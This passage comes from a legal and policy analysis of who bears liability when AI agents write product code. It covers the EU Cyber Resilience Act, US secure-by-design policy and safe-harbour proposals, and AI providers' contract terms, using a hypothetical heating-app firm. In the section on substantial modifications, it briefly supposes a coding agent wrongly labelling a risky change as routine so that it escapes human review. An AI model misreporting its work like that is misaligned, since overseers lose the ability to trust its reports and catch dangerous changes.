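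Other cloud services mostly fall outside the Act. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, and according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a web application used only through a browser is generally not a product under the Act. If the heating firm sold a web-based program for calculating tenants' heating bills, the program would be a product under the liability directive but generally not under the Act. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud providers, but only medium-sized and larger ones, so a six-person firm could avoid both sets of security rules by offering its software only through a browser.

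Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, adds that a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those it uses to build and release software, do not count as remote data processing. The heating firm's coding agents are therefore not part of the regulated product. The Act affects them only through its rules on how the firm develops and tests the app.

### Risk assessment and components

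Article 13 requires a manufacturer to assess its product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The heating firm would have to consider who might want to switch off the boilers, what happens when the radio link fails, and how cold the flats could get.

The assessment determines which of the 13 requirements in Annex I apply. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and keeping essential functions available after an incident. If the manufacturer considers a requirement irrelevant, it must explain why in writing. It must also deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

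Orrick reports that manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security the Act requires, regardless of their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. This differs from the Hand formula, under which a firm may skip a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. The difference may be small, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security and authorities have not yet decided what that means.

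Manufacturers must exercise due diligence on the third-party components they build into their products, including free ones. Depending on the risk, they might check that a component receives regular security updates, has no vulnerabilities listed in public databases, and carries the CE marking, by which its maker declares it compliant. They might also run extra security tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must fix it in its own product, tell whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written.

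The Act does not specify whether AI-written code is the manufacturer's own work or a third-party component. It seems better to read it as the manufacturer's own work. As under the liability directive, a firm that has its product developed for it is still the manufacturer, and the heating firm's agents write code to the firm's instructions. Most of the checks on components also make no sense for code that an agent has just written, which has no CE marking, update history or database entry. An outside library that the agent adds is a component, and the firm has to check it even if no person chose it. The case is harder when an agent copies part of a library into the app without naming it, because the firm may not know there is a component to check.

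The classification makes only a limited difference, because the whole product has to meet the requirements either way. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* concludes that the Act sets the same requirements whether a person or an AI wrote the code. In another article, Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, argues that firms should analyse AI-written code at least as strictly as a third-party library. The Act does not require firms to treat AI-written code more strictly than code their own developers write.

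### Does a person have to read the code?

Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security, but the Act does not require a person to read the code. A firm can review security by attacking a running copy of the product, studying its design or reading its code, and the text does not limit who or what does the work. The recitals describe the requirements as technology-neutral.

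The Act does rule out full automation for some other tasks. Article 13 requires a contact point for users that is not limited to automated tools. Someone must also sign the declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting the requirements. The heating firm would therefore need a person for both tasks, but nobody would have to read the boiler logic.

The best argument for human review rests on the word "effective". If human testers regularly found ways to open a smart door lock that an AI reviewer had missed, an authority could reasonably decide that AI review alone was not effective for door locks. The requirement to be effective also counts against a firm whose only reviewer is an exhausted engineer who approves everything. Orrick explains that manufacturers have to check whether new threats call for new tests, as well as repeat existing tests at intervals.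 A firm that relied on AI review would therefore need to keep the reviewer and its instructions up to date.

It would also need to document what it did. The left column of the table lists some of the documents the Act requires. The right column is an interpretation, since the Act does not mention AI models or prompts.

| Required documentation | What the heating firm might record if it uses only AI review |
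|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk assessment | Which attacks could leave a flat without heat, and why AI review is enough for the code involved |
| Description of development and production processes, and their validation | Which models review changes, what instructions they follow, and how many known vulnerabilities they caught in trials |
| Vulnerability handling | A list of components, an address for reports, and how the firm fixes what it finds |
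| Test reports | Results showing that the app meets each requirement that applies |

Validating the AI reviewer would probably be the hardest part, because reviewers tend to do better on artificial bugs than on real ones. A firm could test its reviewer on vulnerabilities from its own past releases, though a small firm may have too few of them for a reliable result.

The manufacturer has to keep the documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on the market, or for the support period if that is longer. This requirement partly makes up for the liability directive's lack of a record-keeping duty. The documentation would probably not include every agent's log or a record of who approved each change.

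### What the guidance and standards add

The Commission's guidance does not seem to settle how the Act applies to AI-written code. The Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, has no section on it, though it raises the possibility of later guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act. The summaries of the July version by Orrick and cyberresilienceact.eu do not mention AI-written code either. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that national authorities are expected to consult it.

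Technical standards may matter more. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal as a "harmonised standard", authorities presume that a manufacturer which follows it meets the requirements it covers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that the EU had not listed any standards for the Act by that date. The standards on secure development and vulnerability handling were due by 31 October. If the secure development standard required human review, many firms would probably follow it to get the presumption, even though the Act lets them choose another method.

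### Who assesses the product

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. They prepare the documentation, sign the declaration and add the CE marking. The heating app would probably qualify for self-assessment, because boiler control is not on the Act's lists of more sensitive products.

The rules are stricter for "important" products. Makers of password managers, routers and smart door locks can assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an approved equivalent. Otherwise they need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Makers of firewalls need a notified body or a suitable European security certificate. "Critical" products, such as smart meter gateways, face similar rules, and the Commission can make certification compulsory for them.

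A notified body would not normally read every change either. In one procedure, it examines samples of the product's critical parts along with the documentation, and in another it audits the manufacturer's quality system.

A product needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Whether a change is substantial depends on the risk it creates, not its length. A new colour scheme might alter thousands of lines without being substantial. The sensor change was short, but it let an attacker with a radio jammer freeze a flat, so it might well be substantial if the original risk assessment did not cover that danger. A firm that ships 1,000 changes a year has to decide which ones are substantial. If an agent wrongly labelled the sensor change as routine, the change could avoid both human review and a new assessment.

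### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security to the national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker has already used. An example of a severe incident is an intruder inserting malicious code into an update.

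| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Suppose the heating firm establishes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that strangers are switching off boilers through a flaw in its login system. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the firm releases a fix on Friday, it has two weeks from then to submit the final report. It must also tell affected users. These duties apply even to products that went on sale years ago.

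ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, it does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, although the deadlines run from that moment. For severe incidents, it records the time of detection rather than awareness. Manufacturers therefore need their own evidence that they reported on time. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028.

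Under the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. This could be hard to apply to a firm that relies on AI agents. An agent monitoring the server might detect an attack on Saturday night and record it in a log that nobody reads until Monday. It is unclear whether the agent's assessment would start the 24-hour period.

Reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability. But the manufacturer can still face a claim over the flaw, and the response team passes relevant information to the authority that enforces the Act.

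### Releasing with a known vulnerability

Annex I requires manufacturers to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains that the guidance leaves some room for judgement when a manufacturer discovers one shortly before release. The manufacturer has to weigh the flaw's severity, how easily someone could exploit it and the potential harm against any genuine reason to delay the fix briefly. A short delay might, for example, allow one release to fix several vulnerabilities or avoid needlessly shutting down a critical system. Cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk do not by themselves justify leaving a known vulnerability unfixed.

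If an AI reviewer finds the login flaw the day before a planned launch, the heating firm cannot release the app unfixed just because it has paid for the advertising. It would have a better case for launching on schedule if the flaw were very hard to exploit and a version due three days later would fix it along with two other flaws.

A firm with a poor reviewer knows about fewer vulnerabilities, so it has to fix fewer of them before release. The duty to run effective tests is meant to prevent firms from benefiting from poor review, but it works only if somebody examines the tests.

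In July 2026, ENISA published two papers on the growing number of vulnerabilities. Its *Secure by Design and Default Playbook*, aimed mainly at smaller manufacturers, lets a firm fix a vulnerability now, reduce the risk another way, accept it for a set period, or postpone the fix. Freshfields reports that the firm should record its reasons, name someone responsible and set a date to review the decision. Like the guidance, the playbook is not binding.

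ENISA's paper on frontier AI recommends tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a vulnerability, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange is a format for stating whether a vulnerability affects a product. The scoring system covers only publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, so it can help the heating firm with outside libraries but not with a new flaw in its own code.

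### Open-source projects and small firms

Volunteers who give away code without a commercial purpose have no duties under the Act. Foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use can qualify as "open-source software stewards". A steward must adopt a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaching the Act.

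The duty to report vulnerabilities to a component's maintainers could create more work for volunteers as more firms use AI reviewers. The maintainers of curl already had trouble with many false AI-generated reports. The duty to share any fix should help if the fix is sound.

The six-person heating firm would normally count as a microenterprise. Authorities cannot fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, and must consider a firm's size when setting other fines. Small firms can also use a simplified documentation form and should pay lower fees to notified bodies. They still have to assess their risks and test their products.

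### From a breach to compensation

A breach of the Act can also help an injured person win compensation. From 11 December 2027, the Act's product requirements can count as mandatory safety rules under the liability directive, so a product that breaches one can be presumed defective. This applies only if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. An app first sold in early 2027 would be covered by the liability directive but not by these requirements, unless the firm substantially modified it on or after 11 December 2027.

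Suppose the heating firm releases an app in 2028 with a known login flaw, and a stranger uses the flaw to switch off a boiler. A pipe bursts and ruins the homeowner's floor. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is meant to prevent attacks like this, so the homeowner should benefit from the presumption. The neighbour's position is slightly weaker, because Article 13 refers to the health and safety of users and she does not use the app. However, she can cite the recitals, which also mention the effect of cyberattacks on consumers' health and safety more generally.

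If the pipe burst because a battery died, the presumption would probably not apply, even if the firm had broken the Act by failing to protect the app against jamming. That requirement is meant to prevent damage from attacks, and nobody attacked the app. The homeowner could argue that essential functions must remain available after any incident, and that the Act's reporting rules allow for incidents with innocent causes. A court might accept this, but she would be safer trying to prove the defect directly.

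A failure to review the code is even harder for a claimant to use. The presumption applies when the product breaks a safety rule, but Annex I lists tests and reviews as duties of the manufacturer, separate from the properties a product must have. A claimant who proved only that nobody had tested the app might therefore not benefit from the presumption. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the lack of testing had left a known vulnerability in the product.

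The presumption would probably raise s, the share of harm the firm bears, only slightly. The earlier estimate of 28% was based on an assumed 80% success rate for claims. If the presumption raised that rate to 95%, s would be about a third, still well below the 63% at which human review of an ordinary change pays for itself under strict liability.

### Cost, self-assessment and enforcement

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worried that security updates to older products would bring the whole product under the Act, and that every minor update would restart the five-year support period. The July guidance largely resolved both concerns. Only the substantially modified part of an older product has to comply, and minor updates do not automatically restart the period. The Coalition still objects that cloud services may face overlapping rules, and that the guidance is unclear about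 when firms can reuse documents across similar products. Orrick reads the guidance as allowing reuse if the differences do not affect security, which suggests the remaining dispute is about detail.

Compliance costs will probably be hardest on small firms, because a risk assessment takes about as much work for an app with 300 users as for one with 3 million. But a flaw in a small firm's app can do as much damage in each home as a flaw in a large firm's, so exempting small firms would leave their customers to bear the risk.

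The weakness of self-assessment is that a firm that tests badly may also judge its own tests badly. The American regulator's order against D-Link, by contrast, required an outside assessment every two years. But outside assessment of every product would be expensive, and might be out of date within days for an app that agents change constantly. Self-assessment also leaves a signed declaration that an authority can check later, and a firm that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

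The system therefore depends on checks by authorities. The maximum fine for breaking the security requirements or manufacturers' main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state has to write its own penalty rules and find enough skilled staff, so a slow or underfunded state could weaken enforcement. Authorities can order recalls and run coordinated inspections, including by buying products under a false identity. From 11 December 2027, consumer groups will also be able to sue over breaches that may harm consumers, without waiting for an authority to act.

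A small chance of a fine could be enough to make a firm buy AI review. Suppose the heating firm would be fined €200,000 if an authority found out that it had released its app without any security tests, and the chance of that is 2% a year. The expected fine is €4,000 a year. If the firm ships 1,000 changes a year and AI review costs €2 per change, reviewing them all costs €2,000, so the firm saves money by doing it. Having an engineer read them as well would cost another €38,000. If AI review already satisfies the Act, the engineer's work would not reduce the expected fine, and the firm would have no more reason to pay for it even if inspections became ten times as common.

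## US secure-by-design policy and proposals for a safe harbour

Congress has never passed a general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. American policy on secure software has relied on the government's power as a customer and on voluntary promises by software makers. The Biden administration used both to promote "secure by design", the policy that makers should build security into their products instead of leaving customers to add it. It also wanted Congress to make software firms liable for insecure products. The Trump administration has made the main purchasing rule optional and stopped asking for the liability law.

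### Attestation, liability and the pledge

In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required the government's software vendors to attest that they followed secure development practices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its Secure Software Development Framework to match the order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then turned part of the framework into a standard form for vendors to sign. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the form was a response to the SolarWinds attack and smaller attacks blamed on insecure development.

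In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) points out that a vendor who signed falsely could lose the contract and the right to bid for others, and could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the law behind Illumina's settlement. Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, expected private customers to benefit too, because the government mostly buys the same products as everyone else.

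The White House went further in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Techdirt's critical article *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes the main passage. The administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would prevent software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The law would also set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would shield companies from some liability if they could show that they had followed stated practices for developing and maintaining their products securely. The ban on disclaimers would probably not have helped the letting company, because a heating firm of six people has no market power.

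Congress did not pass such a law. CISA meanwhile invited makers of business software to sign a voluntary secure-by-design pledge, which had 68 signers at its launch in May 2024 and more than 250 by early 2025. The signers promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as reducing default passwords and making at least one class of vulnerability measurably less common. CISA could not punish a company that made no progress. Each company chose how to demonstrate its progress, so the companies' reports cannot be combined to measure how much safer their software became. The two officials who had led the programme left CISA in April 2025.

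### Code review in the NIST framework

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide whether to use code review, in which a person looks at the code, code analysis, in which tools examine it, or both, so it does not require human review. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (Hamin, Brackett and Herr, 2024), an Atlantic Council report, likewise describes the practice as "human or software-based security auditing". AI review would count as code analysis. The 2021 order leaned further towards automation and called for automated tools or comparable processes to look for vulnerabilities before each release. The heating firm could have signed the form honestly even though nobody had read the sensor change.

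In 2024 NIST published a supplement on AI, mainly for organisations that build AI models. It treats AI-written and human-written source code alike because it assumes developers will evaluate all code before using it. It does not require a person to evaluate the code.

The framework's flexibility makes it a weak legal standard. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, explains in an interview with Stephanie Pell (Pell and Dempsey (2024), in *The Lawfare Podcast*) that the framework lets a developer define its own risks, so a developer who underestimates them can justify weak precautions. The heating firm could record sensor failure as a low risk, assign it to AI review, and follow its own plan fully, and the flats could still freeze.

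In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2024) finds the same problem in NIST's history. The institute has issued only seven formal federal standards for information processing since 1995, and none since 2015. It now writes frameworks that allow a wide range of practices. Choi infers that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software. Some legislators rely on NIST anyway. A 2018 Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if their security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

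### The reversal

In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to make vendors submit evidence with their attestations, which CISA would check. President Trump's June 2025 order cancelled that plan but kept NIST working on the framework.

The basic attestation rule lasted until 23 January 2026, when Memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), rescinded it. Vought, the head of the White House budget office, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security, distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still assess the risks of what they buy. They may keep using the attestation form and NIST's framework, and may require vendors to supply a list of software components on request. According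 to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the practical effect is a shift from uniform rules to separate ones for each agency.

An agency that still asks for the form can hold a vendor to its answers. But if a vendor's customers stop asking for the form, the vendor makes no statement that could be false, so the False Claims Act gives it less reason to work carefully.

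The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* in March 2026. It is four pages long, compared with 35 for the 2023 strategy (The Record, *New White House cyber strategy pledges to ease regulations*). It mostly announces priorities and leaves the details to later action (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, 2026). In one sentence, the White House promises to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability," and better align regulation.

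The sentence does not specify whose liability should change or in which direction. It comes under the heading "Promote Common Sense Regulation", straight after a complaint about costly checklists, so it more likely means protecting companies. Remarks by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, fit this reading. He told an industry forum that the government did not want to impose a compliance checklist as a way to "blame shift" after an attack. His examples were rules on reporting incidents, which mostly concern companies that suffer attacks rather than those that write faulty software. So far, the phrase does not commit anyone to making software firms pay for defects.

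CISA's pledge was never a condition of selling to the government, and Vought left it off the memorandum's list of optional resources. According to The Record, Cairncross hinted in March at a similar effort to get AI companies to meet basic security standards, but did not name the standards. In October he warned against overregulating AI (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported his departure on 19 November, after clashes with other officials over AI security, so someone else will have to decide what "address liability" means.

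### What a liability law would have to decide

Hamin and colleagues reviewed 123 articles and other writings on software liability, published between 1967 and 2023, and sorted their proposals by the choices a legislator would face. Two people scored each article, partly by judgement, and the sample does not represent the whole literature. No article that discussed open-source developers supported making them liable. Of the 47 that mentioned secure development standards, 34 endorsed them as part of a liability law. Only one explicitly discussed auditing code or testing it by simulated attack, so the literature offers little guidance on who or what should review a change.

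Most of the articles that took a position wanted a law to cover both physical and economic harm. The letting company could then claim its rent refunds. But recent American proposals usually cover only harm from exploited security vulnerabilities. Musser objects that a law limited in this way would expose to liability the Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian hackers compromised in 2017, but not CrowdStrike, whose faulty update caused harm without an attacker. Likewise, the heating firm would owe nothing if a battery died, but might have to pay if a burglar jammed the sensor and caused the same damage. Musser adds that software makers would have a reason to rush out buggy fixes for low-risk vulnerabilities, because they could be liable only for the vulnerabilities.

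A liability law could apply only to large firms, to sensitive sectors such as medical devices, or to software with a sensitive function, such as controlling who can log in. Each limit leaves a gap. A size limit could miss a small firm that supplies a water plant, and a sector limit could miss an email program that many sectors use. *Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) would cap the damages that small firms owe, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure.

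In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed capping a maker's liability at 15% of its annual revenue. Suppose the heating firm earns $2 million a year and an attacker freezes all 300 of the letting company's flats, causing $6 million of damage. The cap would be $300,000, or 5% of the loss. In the worked example, liability for that share is enough to justify AI review, but not nearly enough to justify human review of an ordinary change.

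Musser (2025) notes in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that the proposal does not specify whether the cap applies to each claimant or to all of them together. If 425 large companies could each claim up to 15% of the maker's revenue, the maker could owe 6,375% of it. If they had to share 15%, each would rush to court before the money ran out. Musser suggests letting the maker move every claim into a single class action, where a court would divide a limited fund among the victims.

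Proposals differ on who should enforce software liability law. Dempsey prefers private lawsuits, mainly between businesses, because he doubts that any agency has the expertise and resources to enforce the law. Lipner would rather have government auditors investigate vendors whose products show a pattern of flaws.

The sampled articles discussed negligence and product liability more than any other topic, without reaching a consensus. Product liability had more supporters than negligence, but also more critics. Of the 86 articles that discussed both, only seven endorsed both. Under either approach, the law has to define how secure software must be, and the safe-harbour proposals are meant to define this in advance.

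### How the proposals would treat AI review

Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposes a minimum standard for the product and a safe harbour for the development process. The minimum standard would be a list of well-known mistakes to avoid, such as shipping a default password. CISA would choose them from a catalogue of common weaknesses, which had 934 entries when Dempsey spoke to Pell. A maker whose product contained one of these mistakes would be almost automatically liable for the harm it caused. For other flaws, a court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer at little extra cost. A maker that had followed sound development practices would not be liable for flaws that were hard to detect.

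The list of mistakes does not depend on who reviews the code, so an AI reviewer that removes every default password protects the firm as well as an engineer would. Software can also carry out several of Dempsey's examples of sound practice, such as scanning code and running a program on random inputs. The heating firm could therefore probably qualify for his safe harbour without human review. But the harbour covers only hard-to-detect flaws, and a single test with a dead sensor would have revealed the frozen reading. If an attacker exploited the flaw, the firm would probably have to pay.

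Bambauer and Teplinsky propose a "shield" and a "sword". The shield would give software makers immunity for following listed best practices, and the sword would make them automatically liable for listed worst practices, such as an administrator password that nobody can change. Immunity would apply separately to each issue, so good encryption would not protect the heating firm from a claim about its login system. CISA would update both lists every year and could add worst practices sooner in an emergency.

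Under this plan, how AI review was treated would depend on what CISA put on its list. A requirement to have a person read every security-related change would exclude a firm that relied on AI review, however good the results. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) warn in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* that large firms might lobby for expensive but ineffective requirements to keep smaller competitors out. Mandatory human review could become one of these, since a company with 5,000 engineers can meet it much more easily than the heating firm can.

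The numbers from the worked example show what CISA would need to know. The table gives the total cost to society per change, review plus expected harm, if the firm does only the minimum required for full immunity.

| Defect rate after AI review alone | Safe harbour requires human review as well | Safe harbour accepts AI review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $80 | $102 |
| 0.22% | $80 | $46 |

Requiring human review helps with the weaker AI reviewer but wastes money with the better one. The two rules cost the same if AI review leaves 0.39% of changes with a serious defect. CISA would have to know whether the rate for AI reviewers was above or below that figure for many kinds of software, and check again as the reviewers improved. Bambauer and Teplinsky acknowledge a lack of good data on which practices improve code and by how much. An annual update might also be too slow to keep up with AI.

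A safe harbour could instead depend on results, for example by giving immunity to any firm that releases no more than three serious defects a year, however it reviews its code. Suppose two firms each ship 1,000 changes a year, and one averages two serious defects while the other averages five. If defects occur independently, the better firm would exceed the limit in about one year in seven, and the worse firm would stay within it in about one year in four. Neither firm could know in advance whether it had immunity, which defeats much of the purpose of a safe harbour. Both would also have a reason not to look for defects that nobody had reported.

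Testing the review method before release would give more certainty. An agency could keep a secret set of real, previously unknown flaws and grant immunity to firms whose reviewers, human or AI, caught enough of them. It would have to replace the flaws often, since a model may learn any that become public. The test would let firms use better methods without anyone having to count rare failures, but it would favour reviewers that do well on the agency's examples over those that understand a particular product.

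A law could also offer no safe harbour. The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky would apply product liability to software and ask whether the design was safe, rather than what steps the maker took. Bambauer and Teplinsky explain that following industry standards or documenting hard work would not guarantee immunity under this approach. The heating firm could use whatever review it liked, but it would bear the risk that the review was inadequate.

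| Proposal | What would protect the firm | Would AI review without a person be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Dempsey | Sound practices, for hard-to-detect flaws | Probably |
| Bambauer and Teplinsky | Listed best practices, one issue at a time | Only if CISA's list allows it |
| Sharma and Zipursky | A reasonably safe design | Yes, if it produces one |
| Musser | Reasonable care, judged as for a profession | Only if a court considers it careful |

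### The case against mandates

Vought objects to uniform rules mainly because no single method suits every agency and product. Lipner, who created Microsoft's process for secure development, uses it to show why specific rules go out of date. Dempsey had praised a 168-page version from 2011 as suitably precise. The 32 memory errors it requires developers to fix are those that one 2008 programming tool reported for programs in two languages, so the list is of little use to a firm with other tools. A rule requiring a particular AI model to review code would go out of date even faster.

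Lipner also doubts that a list of forbidden mistakes would work. A default password is easy to avoid, but memory errors come in many forms and account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in major products. Dempsey had argued that the same weaknesses appear year after year and that developers know how to prevent them. Lipner's argument was the stronger one in 2024, when formal verification was too expensive for most software, but it is weaker now that Claude has written proofs ruling out memory crashes in test programs for 123 libraries. Complete commercial products are much larger, but a law could reasonably forbid more kinds of error than it could two years ago.

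Lipner also worries about litigation. Even a firm that qualified for a safe harbour might have to prove it in court, because claimants would treat each vulnerability as evidence that the firm had broken the rules. Money would go to lawyers and expert witnesses instead of engineers. Bambauer and Teplinsky expect clear rules to reduce such disputes. That is plausible for simple requirements, such as encrypting stored data, but less so for AI review. A firm can easily use logs to prove that a model examined a change, but not that the model was good enough.

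As an alternative, Lipner wanted the government to keep attestation, audit selected vendors, and require all vendors to publish their development processes in detail. Customers could then compare vendors, which would reduce the "lemons" problem. The letting company could find out that nobody read the heating firm's changes, but this would do little for the neighbour.

The administration has since repealed the requirement that Lipner favoured over liability. In response to Vought's memorandum, SAFECode said that attestation was not "especially burdensome", because a firm with a mature security programme already did the work and only had to state that it did. SAFECode complained instead that the form covered too little of NIST's framework. Its response is good evidence against Vought's claim about the burden, since it comes from the industry that bore it. However, its reasoning applies to firms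 with mature programmes, and the heating firm may not have one. Vought's other charge, that the process was unproven, is harder to dismiss, but the memorandum contains no evidence that separate rules for each agency will work better.

SAFECode also warned that separate rules would make vendors spend time on paperwork tailored to each agency, and that agencies would need scarce experts to write the rules. It urged agencies to keep relying on NIST's framework. One agency could now require a person to read every change to the heating system's software, while another accepted AI review. If the heating firm sold to both, it would have to run two review processes or apply the stricter one to everything.

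## Who pays: AI providers, software firms, customers and insurers

Suppose the heating firm has to pay the neighbour $20,000 for the damaged ceiling and injured wrist. The firm may think its AI provider should share the bill, because the provider's agent wrote the faulty sensor change. It may also have insurance. Whether the provider or an insurer pays any of the $20,000 depends mostly on contracts the firm accepted long before the pipe burst.

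### What AI providers promise

The main providers of coding tools make their customers responsible for checking the code. GitHub does so most bluntly in its general terms of April 2026: "You are responsible for reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use." Many businesses buy Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, under separate contracts. An older contract, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code*, left customers with "all responsibility for Your Code". GitHub's *Customer Terms* lists the contract that has replaced it for subscriptions bought since 5 March 2026.

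Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires customers to evaluate whether output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", which leaves them to decide when a person should read the code. In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google asks customers to "use discretion before relying on generated content, including code", and makes them responsible for how they use it.

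OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also made customers responsible for evaluating output, "including by utilizing human review". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement left those words out and made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". A newer version took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) requires users of agents to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing what the agents do. It is unclear whether this covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and whether another AI could do the reviewing.

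All four companies offer some customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. For AI output, it covers claims that the output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright, but not harm caused by a bug, such as a burst pipe. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended its indemnity to preview features and removed the usual cap on what it would pay, but only for large customers. Providers may cover infringement but not bugs because they can reduce the copyright risk themselves, for example by filtering out copied code, while the harm from a bug depends on what the customer builds.

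Even the copyright protection may be narrow for software. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere, and nearly all agent-written code is used with code from elsewhere. Read strictly, the exclusion would also remove protection when an engineer reads an agent's change and corrects it. Anthropic's exclusion is milder, applying only to the extent that the modification or combination gave rise to the claim.

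For other losses, Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement both exclude consequential loss and cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the heating firm paid $12,000 and its app froze all 300 flats, causing $6 million of damage, the cap would be 0.2% of the loss. OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence. Anthropic has no such exception, though its limits apply only as far as the law allows.

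Customers may also have to pay providers. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers indemnify the company against claims related to their applications and content, and the cap does not limit what they owe. GitHub's general terms require users to indemnify it against claims over output they build into their products. If the neighbour sued OpenAI or GitHub, the heating firm might have to pay the provider's legal fees as well as any damages. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, covering claims related to customers' inputs or to forbidden uses, but it might argue that the instruction behind the sensor change was an input.

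### A component or a tool?

These terms do not bind the neighbour, because she never accepted them. In the EU, she could therefore try to claim directly against the AI provider. Article 8 of the new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that forms part of a product or connects to it. An online service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

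If the heating app sent every temperature reading to an AI model that decided whether to switch on the boiler, the app could not work without the model. The model would therefore be a component, and its provider could be liable if the model left the boiler off and a flat froze. The coding agent, by contrast, wrote the sensor change in October but had no part in running the app in January, so it is more like the machine that shaped a part than the part itself.

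But the code it wrote is in the app. A claimant could argue that this code is an intangible component and that the AI provider produced it. The provider would answer that the heating firm produced it, because the firm gave the instructions, owned the output and merged it. The provider could add that it supplied only source code, which the directive does not treat as a product. The provider's position seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

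If the claimant won that argument, the provider would still have a defence. Under Article 11, a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The heating firm asked for a boiler that would stop malfunctioning when the radio link dropped out, and did not mention dead batteries. A court would have to decide, mainly from the firm's prompts, whether a defect is attributable to instructions that merely left something out.

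The claimant could also argue that the coding agent is itself a defective finished product, since the directive covers software. She would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage. The provider would point to its instructions to test all output, and a court must take those instructions into account. She could reply that merging code without reading it is a foreseeable use, since AI companies publicly describe doing it themselves.

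On this route, the heating firm's failure to review the code would not reduce what the provider owed her, because Article 13 makes a defendant pay in full even if somebody else's act or omission contributed to the damage. Proving that the agent was defective would be hard. One bad change is weak evidence, because good programmers make mistakes too, and an agent that makes fewer of them arguably provides the safety people expect.

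Many companies sell coding tools built on another company's model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer under the directive. Such a firm could not avoid a claim by blaming the model's developer.

### Sharing the bill between firms

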